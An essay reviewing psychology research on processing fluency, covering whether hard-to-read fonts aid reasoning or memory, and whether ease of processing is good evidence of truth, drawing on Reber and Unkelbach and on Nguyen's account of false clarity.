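Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don’t Help People Solve Math Problems*, point out that the whole difference in scores came from the widget problem. Sixteen of the 20 students with hard print solved it, but only four of the 20 with easy print did. Four was unusually few, since half of another 300 Princeton students solved it. If the easy-print group had done as well as those students, the difference in total scores would have been far from significant (p = .36). The hard font may therefore have seemed helpful mainly because the easy-print group happened to do badly.

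### Seventeen studies

Meyer and colleagues combined the Princeton study with 16 attempts to repeat it, 13 of which were their own. The table shows the average number of problems solved, out of three.

| | People | Easy print | Hard print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Princeton study | 40 | 1.90 | 2.45 |
| Largest study, online | 5,191 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Four studies at Yale | 623 | 2.16 | 2.09 |
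| All 17 studies | 7,367 | 1.43 | 1.42 |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of hard print runs from 0.06 fewer problems solved to 0.05 more. Even the top of that range is less than a tenth of the original difference. The result doesn't depend on the online study, which supplied 70 per cent of the participants. Without it, the averages are about 1.57 for easy print and 1.53 for hard print.

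Alter and his co-authors had a reasonable reply to earlier failures, which was that hard print might help only the most able, because it can't help people who are unable to solve the problems however long they think. Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues (2013) had found some support for this in the last two experiments of *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues*, where hard print improved test scores only among people of high cognitive ability.

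The larger studies don't support this. The Yale students were about as good at the test as the Princeton students, and hard print didn't help them. Meyer and colleagues also gave 5,325 people a second try after telling them that the tempting answers, such as 100 minutes, were wrong. With these hints, 2,145 people solved all three problems, so they had the ability. Before the hints, they had averaged 2.46 correct answers with easy print and 2.45 with hard print. In 2020, Sirota and colleagues reported that hard fonts didn't help with mathematical or non-mathematical problems, however good people were with numbers.

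### Longer thinking, same answers

People in the online study did find the hard font harder to read, rating it 3.7 on a five-point scale of reading difficulty, compared with 1.8 for the easy font. Across the four studies that recorded response times, people averaged 53 seconds with hard print and 50 with easy print, but only those who scored highest on a separate reasoning test slowed down.

When people take three seconds longer over hard print, they may be spending that time reading rather than thinking. Thompson and colleagues tried to rule this out by having people give a quick first answer, rate how right it felt, and then reconsider. *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency in the monitoring* (Thompson, Ackerman and colleagues, 2013), a reply to Alter and his co-authors, reports that hard print didn't delay the first answer but did make people reconsider for longer. Yet they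 didn't change their answers more often. Their first answers felt as right as with easy print, and they were as confident in their final ones. Thompson and colleagues suggest that hard print caused a vague unease, which led most people to justify their first answer instead of questioning it.

So the proposal seems to fail because hard print didn't lead people to question their first answer, even when reading felt difficult. Many could solve the problems once they knew that the tempting answer was wrong.

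How easily an answer came to mind did predict how carefully people thought. The faster it came, the more right it felt, and the less time people spent reconsidering it. Alter and his co-authors argued that hard print also affects how easily an answer comes to mind, but in Thompson and colleagues' experiments, people produced their first answers equally fast whether the font was easy or hard to read. The link between fast answers and less reconsidering is only a correlation, but it suggests why changing the font might not make people think more carefully. Even if ease does make people careless, what matters may be how easily they produce an answer, rather than how easily they read the question.

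### Syllogisms, bets and nonsense

The evidence from other reasoning tasks is little better. Alter and colleagues found that hard-to-read print helped people judge arguments in which logic conflicts with what they believe. But they reported data for only two such arguments. They left out four comparable ones that didn't show the effect, on the grounds that nearly everyone got them right or nearly everyone got them wrong. Meyer and colleagues count one later success with this kind of task and four failures.

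The researchers found slightly more evidence that hard print helps when they tested bets on American football. Gamblers tend to back the favourite even when it has to win by a set margin for the bet to pay, probably because they think about who will win and neglect the margin. Among 12,449 people, 61.5 per cent backed the favourite when the question was in easy print, and 60 per cent when it was in hard print. The difference appeared only when the researchers asked whether people would bet on the favourite. When people had to choose between the two teams, the figures were 65.5 and 65.4 per cent.

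In four studies by Tracy, Porot and colleagues, people rated meaningless but impressive-sounding statements as less profound when the font was hard to read. They may have thought harder and noticed that the statements were meaningless, or they may just have liked them less, since people often give lower ratings to things that are hard to read. If they were thinking more critically, a hard-to-read font should lower ratings of meaningless statements more than ratings of sensible ones.

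Hard print can even make people rely more on shortcuts. In Mohsenin and Munz's shopping experiments, difficult reading made people rely more on cues such as a well-known brand. In another of Alter and colleagues' experiments, difficult lettering had the opposite effect, making people depend less on superficial cues when judging a persuasive message. Mohsenin and Munz's results deserve more weight because they come from six preregistered experiments.

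### How many animals did Moses take on the ark?

Most people asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. It seems to occur because Moses and Noah have much in common, and few people make the mistake when Nixon replaces Moses in the question.

Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, tested whether people notice the error more often when the font is hard to read. They told students that some questions might be faulty, gave an example, and asked them to write "can't say" if they met one. Each student then answered an ordinary question, about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives, followed by a misleading one. The misleading question was about Moses in the first experiment and about what swallowed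 Joshua in the second, though the man swallowed in the biblical story is Jonah.

| | Easy print | Hard print |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment (Moses)** | | |
| Fell for the misleading question | 15 of 17 | 8 of 15 |
| Said the misleading question had no answer | 1 of 17 | 6 of 15 |
| Answered "Switzerland" to the ordinary question | 15 of 17 | 8 of 15 |
| **Second experiment (Joshua)** | | |
| Fell for the misleading question | 14 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
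| Said the misleading question had no answer | 7 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Answered "Switzerland" to the ordinary question | 19 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

Students who read the hard font fell for the misleading questions less often, but they also did worse on the ordinary question, whose answer was Switzerland. Some named another country, and others said they didn't know. Song and Schwarz conclude that hard print makes people less likely to trust the first answer that comes to mind, which helps when that answer is wrong and hurts when it is right. If hard print had only made students read more closely, they shouldn't have done worse on the ordinary question.

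The gains and losses almost exactly cancel out. Counting both kinds of question in both experiments, students gave the correct response 45 per cent of the time with easy print and 46 per cent with hard print. Hard print raised the share of correct responses to misleading questions by about 23 percentage points and lowered it for the ordinary question by about 21. If s is the proportion of questions that are misleading, the overall change in points is

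23 × s − 21 × (1 − s)

Hard print would therefore help only if nearly half the questions were misleading. If one in ten were, hard print would lower the share of correct answers by about 17 percentage points.

These figures are rough because the samples were small. An exact test of how many students fell for the Moses question in the first experiment gives a p-value of about 0.05. Combining the two experiments gives stronger evidence for both the gain on misleading questions and the loss on the ordinary one.

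Meyer and colleagues later put the Moses question to 539 people who were waiting for fireworks in Boston. Sixty-nine per cent of those who read it in easy print answered "two", as did 66 per cent of those who read it in hard print. The difference has a margin of error of about eight points, so the study rules out an effect close to the 35-point difference in the first experiment. Unlike in that experiment, the researchers didn't tell people that questions might be faulty. Perhaps hard print makes people more suspicious only when they already have a reason to expect a trick. If so, it would do little to make readers question a news story or an advertisement they have no reason to doubt.

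### Hard fonts and learning

Teachers became interested in hard-to-read fonts after a 2011 paper by Diemand-Yauman, Oppenheimer and Vaughan. In a laboratory experiment, people remembered more of what they read when the font was hard to read. In a second study, high-school students given a semester's class materials in hard-to-read fonts did better on their assessments than students given the same materials in ordinary fonts.

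The idea resembled an established principle of learning, that some difficulties help memory. Psychologists call these desirable difficulties, and examples include spacing out study sessions and having to produce part of an answer instead of reading it. But these change what a learner does with the material, while a hard font may only make the words take longer to recognize.

Later experiments on fonts gave mixed results. In 2015, Meyer and colleagues still thought that, on balance, hard-to-read fonts might aid memory but not reasoning. In 2018, Xie, Zhou and Liu combined 39 experiments and found almost no effect on recall (d = −0.01) or the ability to apply what people had learned (d = 0.03). People did expect to learn less from hard-to-read fonts (d = −0.43), another case in which ease affects predictions about memory more than memory itself. Other researchers have criticised the methods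 of this meta-analysis.

Researchers may simply not have found the right amount of difficulty. In 2018 a team in Australia released Sans Forgetica, a font with gaps in its backward-leaning letters, and said that it improved memory. Taylor, Sanson and colleagues describe the team's two unpublished experiments in *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties*. In the first, 96 students remembered 69 per cent of word pairs in the new font and 68 per cent in an ordinary one. Its advantage was mainly over two other hard-to-read fonts, in which students remembered 61 per cent each. In the second, 303 students remembered 57 per cent of the information from passages in Sans Forgetica and 50 per cent from those in Arial.

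Taylor and colleagues first confirmed that people found Sans Forgetica harder to read than Arial, then tested memory in three experiments:

| | People | Arial | Sans Forgetica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs recalled | 156 | 50.5% | 40.3% |
| Factual questions about passages | 300 | 73.2% | 74.7% |
| Questions about concepts in passages | 275 | 37.1% | 37.6% |

Each word pair appeared for only a tenth of a second, so people may not have been able to read some of the pairs in Sans Forgetica. The experiments with passages are a fairer test of the font because people read at their own pace. They were also precise enough to rule out a benefit of five percentage points. But both tested memory after only about five minutes, and the benefits of desirable difficulties often appear later. One 2017 study found a larger benefit of hard fonts after two weeks.

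### Helpful for some learners?

Researchers have also looked for learners whom hard print might help. Lehmann, Goussios and Seufert (2016) reasoned that deciphering hard print takes up some of a reader's working memory, the capacity to hold and update information in mind, so only people with plenty to spare could benefit. Among 47 students who read a text about time zones, those with better working memory remembered and understood more when the print was hard.

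However, with easy print, students with better working memory understood slightly less, if anything, which is hard to explain. The result for understanding was also significant only when the analysis adjusted for what students already knew.

Weissgerber, Terhorst and Rummer (2023), in *Is the perceptual disfluency effect moderated by working memory capacity?*, repeated the study with the same text and tests. Neither the font, working memory nor their combination significantly affected what the 96 participants remembered or understood. Their sample was about twice the original, but they calculated that a reliable test needed about 150 people. *A Multiverse Lack of Replication for Working Memory Capacity as Moderator* reports a laboratory study of 220 people. The researchers analysed the data in many reasonable ways and found no effect in any of them.

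Harder reading may still have small benefits in special conditions. Geller and Still (2018), in *Testing Expectancy, but not Judgements of Learning, Moderate the Disfluency Effect*, had 84 students read words aloud, some of which disappeared behind a row of symbols after 80 milliseconds. Students who didn't expect a memory test later recognised more of the obscured words than the ordinary ones, but students who expected a test did not. The difference between the groups was barely significant (p = .049). Students who expect a test may already process every word carefully, so the difficulty adds little. Since students usually know when a test is coming, hard-to-read print would help little in a classroom.

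*Challenging the notion of a general disfluency effect* (2026) tested whether hard-to-read print helps people learn simple material. In its first experiment, 76 students read about ecological communities in either short, simple sentences or long, complicated ones. Some read a clean copy, and others read a copy made hard to read by repeated printing and scanning. The poor copy improved memory for the simply written text (p = .043), but not for the complicated text. It didn't significantly improve students' ability to apply what they had read. Students also spent much longer on the poor copy, which may be why they remembered more. If so, a teacher could get the same benefit by giving them more time with a clean copy.

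### Asking people to check

Hard print slows people down a little and sometimes makes them less willing to give an answer, but it doesn't show them what might be wrong. General warnings have a similar weakness. Song and Schwarz told all their students to expect faulty questions, yet 15 of the 17 who read easy print still said that Moses took two of each animal. Earlier studies found that the illusion persists even when people are looking for errors.

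More specific prompts seem to work better. The 2,145 people who solved all three maths problems with Meyer and colleagues' hints had first got about one in six answers wrong, then corrected them once they knew the tempting answers were wrong. Counting only these people overstates how useful the hints are, because the other 60 per cent of participants still got at least one problem wrong. A hint also gives more information than a request to check, since it rules out the most tempting answer.

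Asking people to judge whether each statement is true when they first read it largely prevents repetition from making the statements seem truer, at least for a day or two, even though the question doesn't reveal which ones are true. It also directs their attention to the claim, whereas a hard-to-read font directs it to the lettering.

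## When ease is good evidence and when it is not

Nobody can check every claim they meet, so people will go on believing some claims because they are easy to take in. Experiments tend to make this look foolish, partly because researchers usually pick equal numbers of true and false statements and repeat both kinds equally often. This design removes any link between repetition and truth that may exist outside the laboratory. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that beliefs based on ease can be justified, because most of the statements people meet are true.

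### The case for trusting ease

Reber and Unkelbach ask whether ease gives people a reason to think a statement is true, not whether believing it would benefit them. A woman at risk of heart disease might benefit from believing she is healthy, because worry could raise her blood pressure, but that benefit is not evidence that she is healthy.

One standard for deciding when ease is good evidence comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who argued in 1986 that a belief is justified if it comes from a mental process that produces true beliefs often enough. The person doesn't have to know why the process works. In a 2002 study by Goldstein and Gigerenzer, for example, German students who had heard of San Diego but not San Antonio tended to guess that San Diego was larger, which was correct at the time. On Goldman's view, their belief could be justified even if they had never wondered why big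 cities are better known.

The argument has four steps:

1. Repetition makes a statement easier to process.
2. Most of the statements people meet are true.
3. So a statement that feels easy is more likely to be true than false.
4. A process that is right more often than wrong can justify a belief, so ease can.

The third step uses Bayes' theorem:

P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)]

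Here P(true) is the proportion of statements a person has met that are true, and P(easy | true) is the proportion of those true statements that feel easy. Reber and Unkelbach assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy. The two "easy" terms then cancel, which leaves P(true | easy) = P(true). If 90 per cent of the statements someone has met are true, then 90 per cent of the ones that feel easy are also true.

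They then estimate how often people who rely on ease would be right. In a 2009 study by Unkelbach and Stahl, 71 students judged 58.7 per cent of repeated statements true. Rounding this to 60 per cent, and supposing that 90 per cent of repeated statements are true, gives

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

so people would be right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent from guessing. Someone who called every repeated statement true would be right 90 per cent of the time. On these figures, people's mistake is to trust ease too little.

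### What could be wrong with each step

Repetition makes statements easier to process, but so do black ink and rhyme. A false statement can also feel easy because it resembles a true one the person has heard. Reber and Unkelbach think people generally can't tell these sources of ease apart, so ease is an imperfect sign that they have met a statement before. This is probably the least damaging objection, since print colour has so little influence on belief.

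The claim that most statements are true is harder to defend. Reber and Unkelbach point out that people generally say what they believe, and that a 2010 study found errors in fewer than 2 per cent of cases in both Wikipedia and a professional database on cancer. But encyclopaedias are unusually careful, and sincere people can share a mistake. People also choose whom they listen to. Someone who gets health advice from an anti-vaccine forum may hear mostly false claims about vaccines, even if most of what they hear in a day, such as bus times and football scores, is true. That high overall average would not help them judge the next claim about vaccines. People rely on ease most when they know little about a subject, so theaspect that matters is the proportion of true claims on those subjects.

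Selective exposure can mislead people even if everything they hear is true. Reber and Unkelbach describe a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, who asked people to compare causes of death. Stomach cancer was about five times as common as homicide, but the news covered homicide far more. Accurate reports of homicides can therefore make it easy to believe that homicide is the greater danger.

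The cancelled terms show a problem with the third step. If true and false statements feel equally easy, ease is not evidence of truth. An easy statement then has a 90 per cent chance of being true only because 90 per cent of all the statements the person has met are true, and a statement that feels hard has the same chance. Ease is evidence of truth only if it is more common among true statements than among false ones.

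Reber and Unkelbach give two reasons why true statements should be easier to process than false ones. The Great Pyramid has one true height and countless possible false ones, so people should hear the true figure more often than any particular false one. True statements also fit together, which makes them easier to process. Neither reason applies well to a falsehood that has become standard, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Advertising and political campaigns can make a falsehood standard by deliberately repeating it, and Reber and Unkelbach accept both as exceptions to their argument.

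A reviewer of their paper raised a further difficulty by counting all possible statements, including those nobody has ever made. Suppose one in 1,000 is true, and a third of the true ones feel easy but only one in 1,000 of the false ones do. An easy statement is then about 250 times as likely to be true as a statement picked at random, but its chance of being true is still only one in four. Reber and Unkelbach reply that their argument concerns only statements a person has met. This is fair, but it means the argument gives people no reason to disbelieve a claim because it is new to them. They acknowledge this, and add that authoritarian governments suppress true information so that people won't become familiar with it.

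The last step depends on how reliable a process has to be. Goldman required a high proportion of true beliefs, whereas Reber and Unkelbach required only a proportion just above chance. A method that is wrong 42 times in 100 might be good enough for a quiz, but hardly for choosing a medicine. It is also unclear which process to assess. Trusting ease in general may be reliable while trusting it in advertisements is not, and someone reading an advertisement is doing both. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects any theory that bases justification on reliability.

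### How repetition can reverse the odds

How well ease indicates truth depends heavily on which claims people repeat. Suppose someone meets 1,000 claims, half of them true, and 60 per cent of the true claims and 40 per cent of the false ones feel easy. Of the 500 claims that feel easy, 60 per cent are true. If campaigners then repeat the false claims until 80 per cent of them feel easy, only about 43 per cent of the easy claims are true.

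| | Feel easy | Feel hard |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 300 | 200 |
| False claims, before the campaign | 200 | 300 |
| False claims, after the campaign | 400 | 100 |

Before the campaign, the probability that an easy claim is true is

300 / (300 + 200) = 0.60

and afterwards it is

300 / (300 + 400) ≈ 0.43

Someone who believes the easy claims and rejects the hard ones is right 60 per cent of the time before the campaign but only 40 per cent of the time after it, which is worse than tossing a coin. Hard claims are now more likely to be true than easy ones, with a 67 per cent chance of being true. The true claims feel the same as they did before, so the person cannot tell from them that the rule has stopped working.

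Reber and Unkelbach could object that the example starts from even odds. If 90 per cent of the claims are true and the other figures stay the same, an easy claim still has an 87 per cent chance of being true after the campaign, but a hard claim has a 95 per cent chance. Most easy claims are true, as they argue, but ease is now a reason to trust a claim slightly less. Their argument supports believing most of what one hears in such a world, but not using ease to decide what to believe.

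### Learning that ease means false

After such a campaign, people would do better to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007) suggests that they can learn to. In one experiment, participants judged obvious statements, such as "Aluminum is heavier than gold", and found out after each answer whether they were right. For some, all the true statements were in faint colours and all the false ones in clear colours. These participants then judged obscure statements, such as "Methuselah was the grandfather of Noah", without feedback, and called the faint ones true more often than the clear ones. The effects of contrast were very large (d between 1.09 and 1.65). In another experiment, participants who had learned the reversed rule from contrast also applied it to repetition. Unkelbach concluded that people learn from experience how well ease indicates truth and use it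 accordingly.

Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, tested whether people can learn the reversed rule when ease comes from repetition. They trained 45 students with feedback on 60 obvious statements. For some students the false statements were the clear ones, as in Unkelbach's study, and for others they were the ones the students had already read. Students trained on contrast later called 46 per cent of clear statements true and 51 per cent of faint ones, a small reversal. Those trained on repetition still called more of the repeated statements true (62 per cent) than the new ones (54 per cent).

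This may mean that a lifetime of experience has linked repetition to truth too strongly for one session to undo. A simpler possibility is that students in the repetition group felt too little extra ease to learn anything from it. During training, students answered clear statements faster than faint ones (3.7 seconds against 4.1), but repetition made almost no difference to their speed (2.6 seconds against 2.7). The experiment also had no group with ordinary training, so it can't show whether reversed training at least weakened the effect of repetition.

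The second experiment had such a group. Forty-seven students trained on contrast, some with the ordinary rule (clear means true) and some with the reversed one. They then judged obscure statements that varied in both contrast and repetition. These are the percentages they called true:

| | Repeated, clear | Repeated, faint | New, clear | New, faint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.5 | 56 | 54 | 49 |
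| Reversed training | 70 | 77.5 | 54.5 | 60 |

Students with reversed training preferred faint statements but still believed repeated ones more. Repetition influenced them about twice as much as it did the other group (16.5 percentage points against 8). If they had learned a general rule that ease means false, repetition should have had a weaker or opposite effect on them. They may have relied more on repetition because they no longer trusted clear print.

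Reversal shows that training can override the link between ease and truth. It doesn't show that people learned the link in the first place, since training could equally override an inborn tendency. Silva and colleagues suggest that the original link may remain after training, and that people learn a different response for that setting. Reber and Unkelbach make a similar point about murder mysteries. Readers learn that the obvious suspect is never guilty, but they presumably don't apply this rule to real crimes.

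*Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports both effects, which is slightly better evidence that people learn what ease indicates. If people associated ease only with truth, repetition should make information seem less fake. They could instead have learned that repetition goes with truth in some contexts and with fake news in others.

### Choosing the name that comes to mind faster

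Researchers can't easily measure how well ease indicates truth in everyday life, because nobody has a list of all the claims a person has met. They can more easily study quantities they can look up, such as the populations of cities. In 2005 Schooler and Hertwig proposed a rule for comparing such quantities, called the fluency heuristic. A person using it who recognises two objects infers that the one whose name comes to mind faster is larger or more successful. The rule resembles the availability heuristic, but it depends on how fast the name comes to mind rather than on examples.

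The rule should work when the media mention larger things more often, because frequent mentions make names easier to retrieve. Schooler and Hertwig used a computer model of memory to show that this was possible. In *Fluency Heuristic*, Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues (2008) then tested it with people. They timed how quickly 160 students in Basel indicated whether they recognised names from five groups: American cities, German companies, musicians, athletes and billionaires. For each pair of names that a student recognised, the researchers checked whether the one recognised faster ranked higher in population, revenue, record sales or wealth. They ignored time differences of less than a tenth of a second, which people can barely notice.

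The faster name was the right answer in 66 per cent of pairs for cities and in 58 per cent for companies and musicians, with athletes and billionaires in between. The rule also tended to be more accurate when the difference in speed was larger. Hertwig and colleagues would hesitate to rely on such accuracy for a choice as risky as picking mushrooms. They chose groups for which they expected the rule to work, so its average accuracy across all topics could be lower.

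In another experiment, 80 students in Berlin chose the higher-ranking object in each pair. These results are for pairs in which they recognised both names:

| | Cities | Companies | Musicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule correct | 67% | 60% | 56% |
| Students correct | 71% | 58% | 59% |
| Students' choices that matched the rule | 74% | 63% | 68% |
| Matches expected by chance | 59% | 53% | 52% |

The last row is above 50 per cent because two methods that are both fairly accurate will often agree. If the rule is right with probability h and a student with probability s, they should agree by chance in

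h × s + (1 − h) × (1 − s)

of the pairs. Hertwig and colleagues calculated this for each student and averaged the results. The students' choices matched the rule 11 to 16 percentage points more often than this.

That gap doesn't prove the students used the rule. A student may choose Chicago over Mesa because she knows Chicago has skyscrapers and a famous basketball team. Chicago also comes to mind faster, so her choice matches the rule even if speed played no part in it. The chance calculation doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that the student's errors and the rule's errors are unrelated.

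To separate ease from knowledge, the researchers had 50 other students count syllables in city names, which made the names easier to recognise later without teaching the students anything about the cities. The students were then asked which city was larger in pairs where they had counted syllables for only one name. They chose that city 55 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect (d = 0.37). Ease therefore seems to influence these choices, but this experiment is not evidence that it accounts for most of the matches in the table. The result also shows the rule's weakness, since counting syllables has nothing to do with population.

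People seem to use the rule mainly when they have little else to go on. Marewski and Schooler reported in 2007 that it described people's choices best when they recognised both objects but knew nothing useful about them. Similarly, when people judged the truth of statements in one experiment in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, they relied on whether a statement came from an expert or a layperson, and photographs beside the statements made no difference. But Unkelbach and Greifeneder found that repetition still influenced people who also had advice about whether a statement was true.

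### When clarity ends the inquiry

Reber and Unkelbach are mostly concerned with what people come to believe, while the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), is more concerned with when they stop thinking. People have limited time and attention, so they need a way to decide when they have thought about something enough. Nguyen proposes that they use the feeling of clarity, the sense of understanding something. They keep thinking if they feel confused and move on if the matter feels clear. But people can feel that they understand something when they don't, so anyone who can produce that feeling can get them to stop asking questions before they find the flaws.

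Ease is only one part of clarity, and Nguyen grants that few people would abandon an important inquiry just because a sentence read smoothly. Real understanding also lets people connect facts, classify new cases and explain things to others. A manipulator tries to make all of this feel easy, and has an advantage over an honest teacher because the manipulator's explanation doesn't have to fit the facts.

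Conspiracy theories are Nguyen's main example. A single secret plot can explain why scientists, journalists and neighbours all disagree with the believer. It can even make criticism look like evidence for the theory. If a leader predicts that the press will call him a liar, and it does, he seems to have been right. One Flat Earth believer told CNN that life and the universe now felt "more manageable".

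Clarity can also mislead when nobody is trying to manipulate anyone. Universities have good reasons to use grade averages and citation counts, which are easy to compare and combine. Nguyen worries that students and scholars then judge their own work by these numbers, and that the numbers seem so clear that nobody asks whether they measure what matters.

Nguyen presents the link between clarity and stopping inquiry as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. The existing evidence is mixed. Thompson and colleagues found that people spent less time reconsidering answers that came to mind quickly, as he would expect. However, in the lecture experiments by Carpenter and colleagues, students who saw the smooth lecturer were more confident but did not spend significantly less time on the script afterwards. This is only weak evidence against him, because a one-minute video about cats is very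 different from a conspiracy theory. A better test would give people a clear or a confusing version of the same flawed explanation and record how many go on to read evidence against it.

### Where the two views conflict

Nguyen cites Reber and Unkelbach's argument and accepts that ease is a good guide where most claims are true. They in turn accept that it can mislead people about advertising and politics. The two views are also compatible on many everyday decisions, because a claim can be probable enough to believe and still worth checking. If p is the probability that it is true, and a check would always expose a false claim, checking is worthwhile when

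(1 − p) × cost of being wrong > cost of checking

If the probability p that a claim is true is 0.90, it is worth checking when a mistake would be more than ten times as bad as the inconvenience of checking. If p is 0.43, as in the example after the campaign, a mistake has to be only about 1.8 times as bad. Someone can agree with Reber and Unkelbach that ease can be evidence of truth and still look up the dose of a medicine, because a wrong dose can do serious harm and checking takes little effort.

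Unkelbach and Nguyen differ mainly on whether people would notice that ease had stopped being reliable. If people learn how far to trust ease, as Unkelbach proposes, a run of easy but false claims should make them more cautious. Nguyen agrees that people can change their habits, but he thinks false clarity can hide the evidence that would make them do so, because someone satisfied with an explanation has little reason to look for a correction. Some subjects also never provide an obvious correction. People with a bad theory of morality may never find out that it is wrong, as engineers with a bad theory of bridges would when a bridge collapsed. Reber and Unkelbach see a related problem with opinions that have no clear external test. People who live in a monarchy may find it easy to believe that monarchy is a good form of government just because they are used to it.

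The training experiments support Nguyen's argument. Students learned that ease could be a sign of falsehood only after answering many questions and being told immediately each time whether they were right, and people almost never get such feedback when they read the news. Even after this training, the students in Silva and colleagues' second experiment did not apply the lesson to repeated statements.

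Nguyen also gives a reason to expect that ease won't stay reliable. Reber and Unkelbach take the proportion of true claims in the environment as given. But the more people trust ease, the more others gain by making false claims easy to process. Reber and Unkelbach could answer, consistently with Goldman's standard, that beliefs based on ease would then lose their justification. That answer would be little help to the believers, who couldn't tell from the feeling of ease that anything had changed.

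Careful thought reduces the effect of repetition on judgements of truth but does not remove it. In *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement*, Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello (2016) told some of their 113 students to judge statements carefully and others to give their first intuition. Half the students also had to remember a string of characters. Repetition raised truth ratings by 1.45 points on a seven-point scale across all the groups, and by 1.03 points among those who judged carefully with nothing else to remember. In a second experiment, similar conditions reversed the effect of clear print, so people may find it easier to correct for print than for repetition.

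Nguyen recommends that people be suspicious of ideas that are too satisfying, as many already are of snacks designed to be irresistible. He wants them to investigate such ideas. Rejecting them outright would often be a mistake, because good explanations feel clear too. In the worked example, before the campaign, someone who rejected easy claims and believed hard ones would have been right only 40 per cent of the time. People rely on ease because they have little time to investigate, so they would do best to spend that time on claims that someone benefits from repeating, and on subjects where people rarely discover their mistakes without checking.
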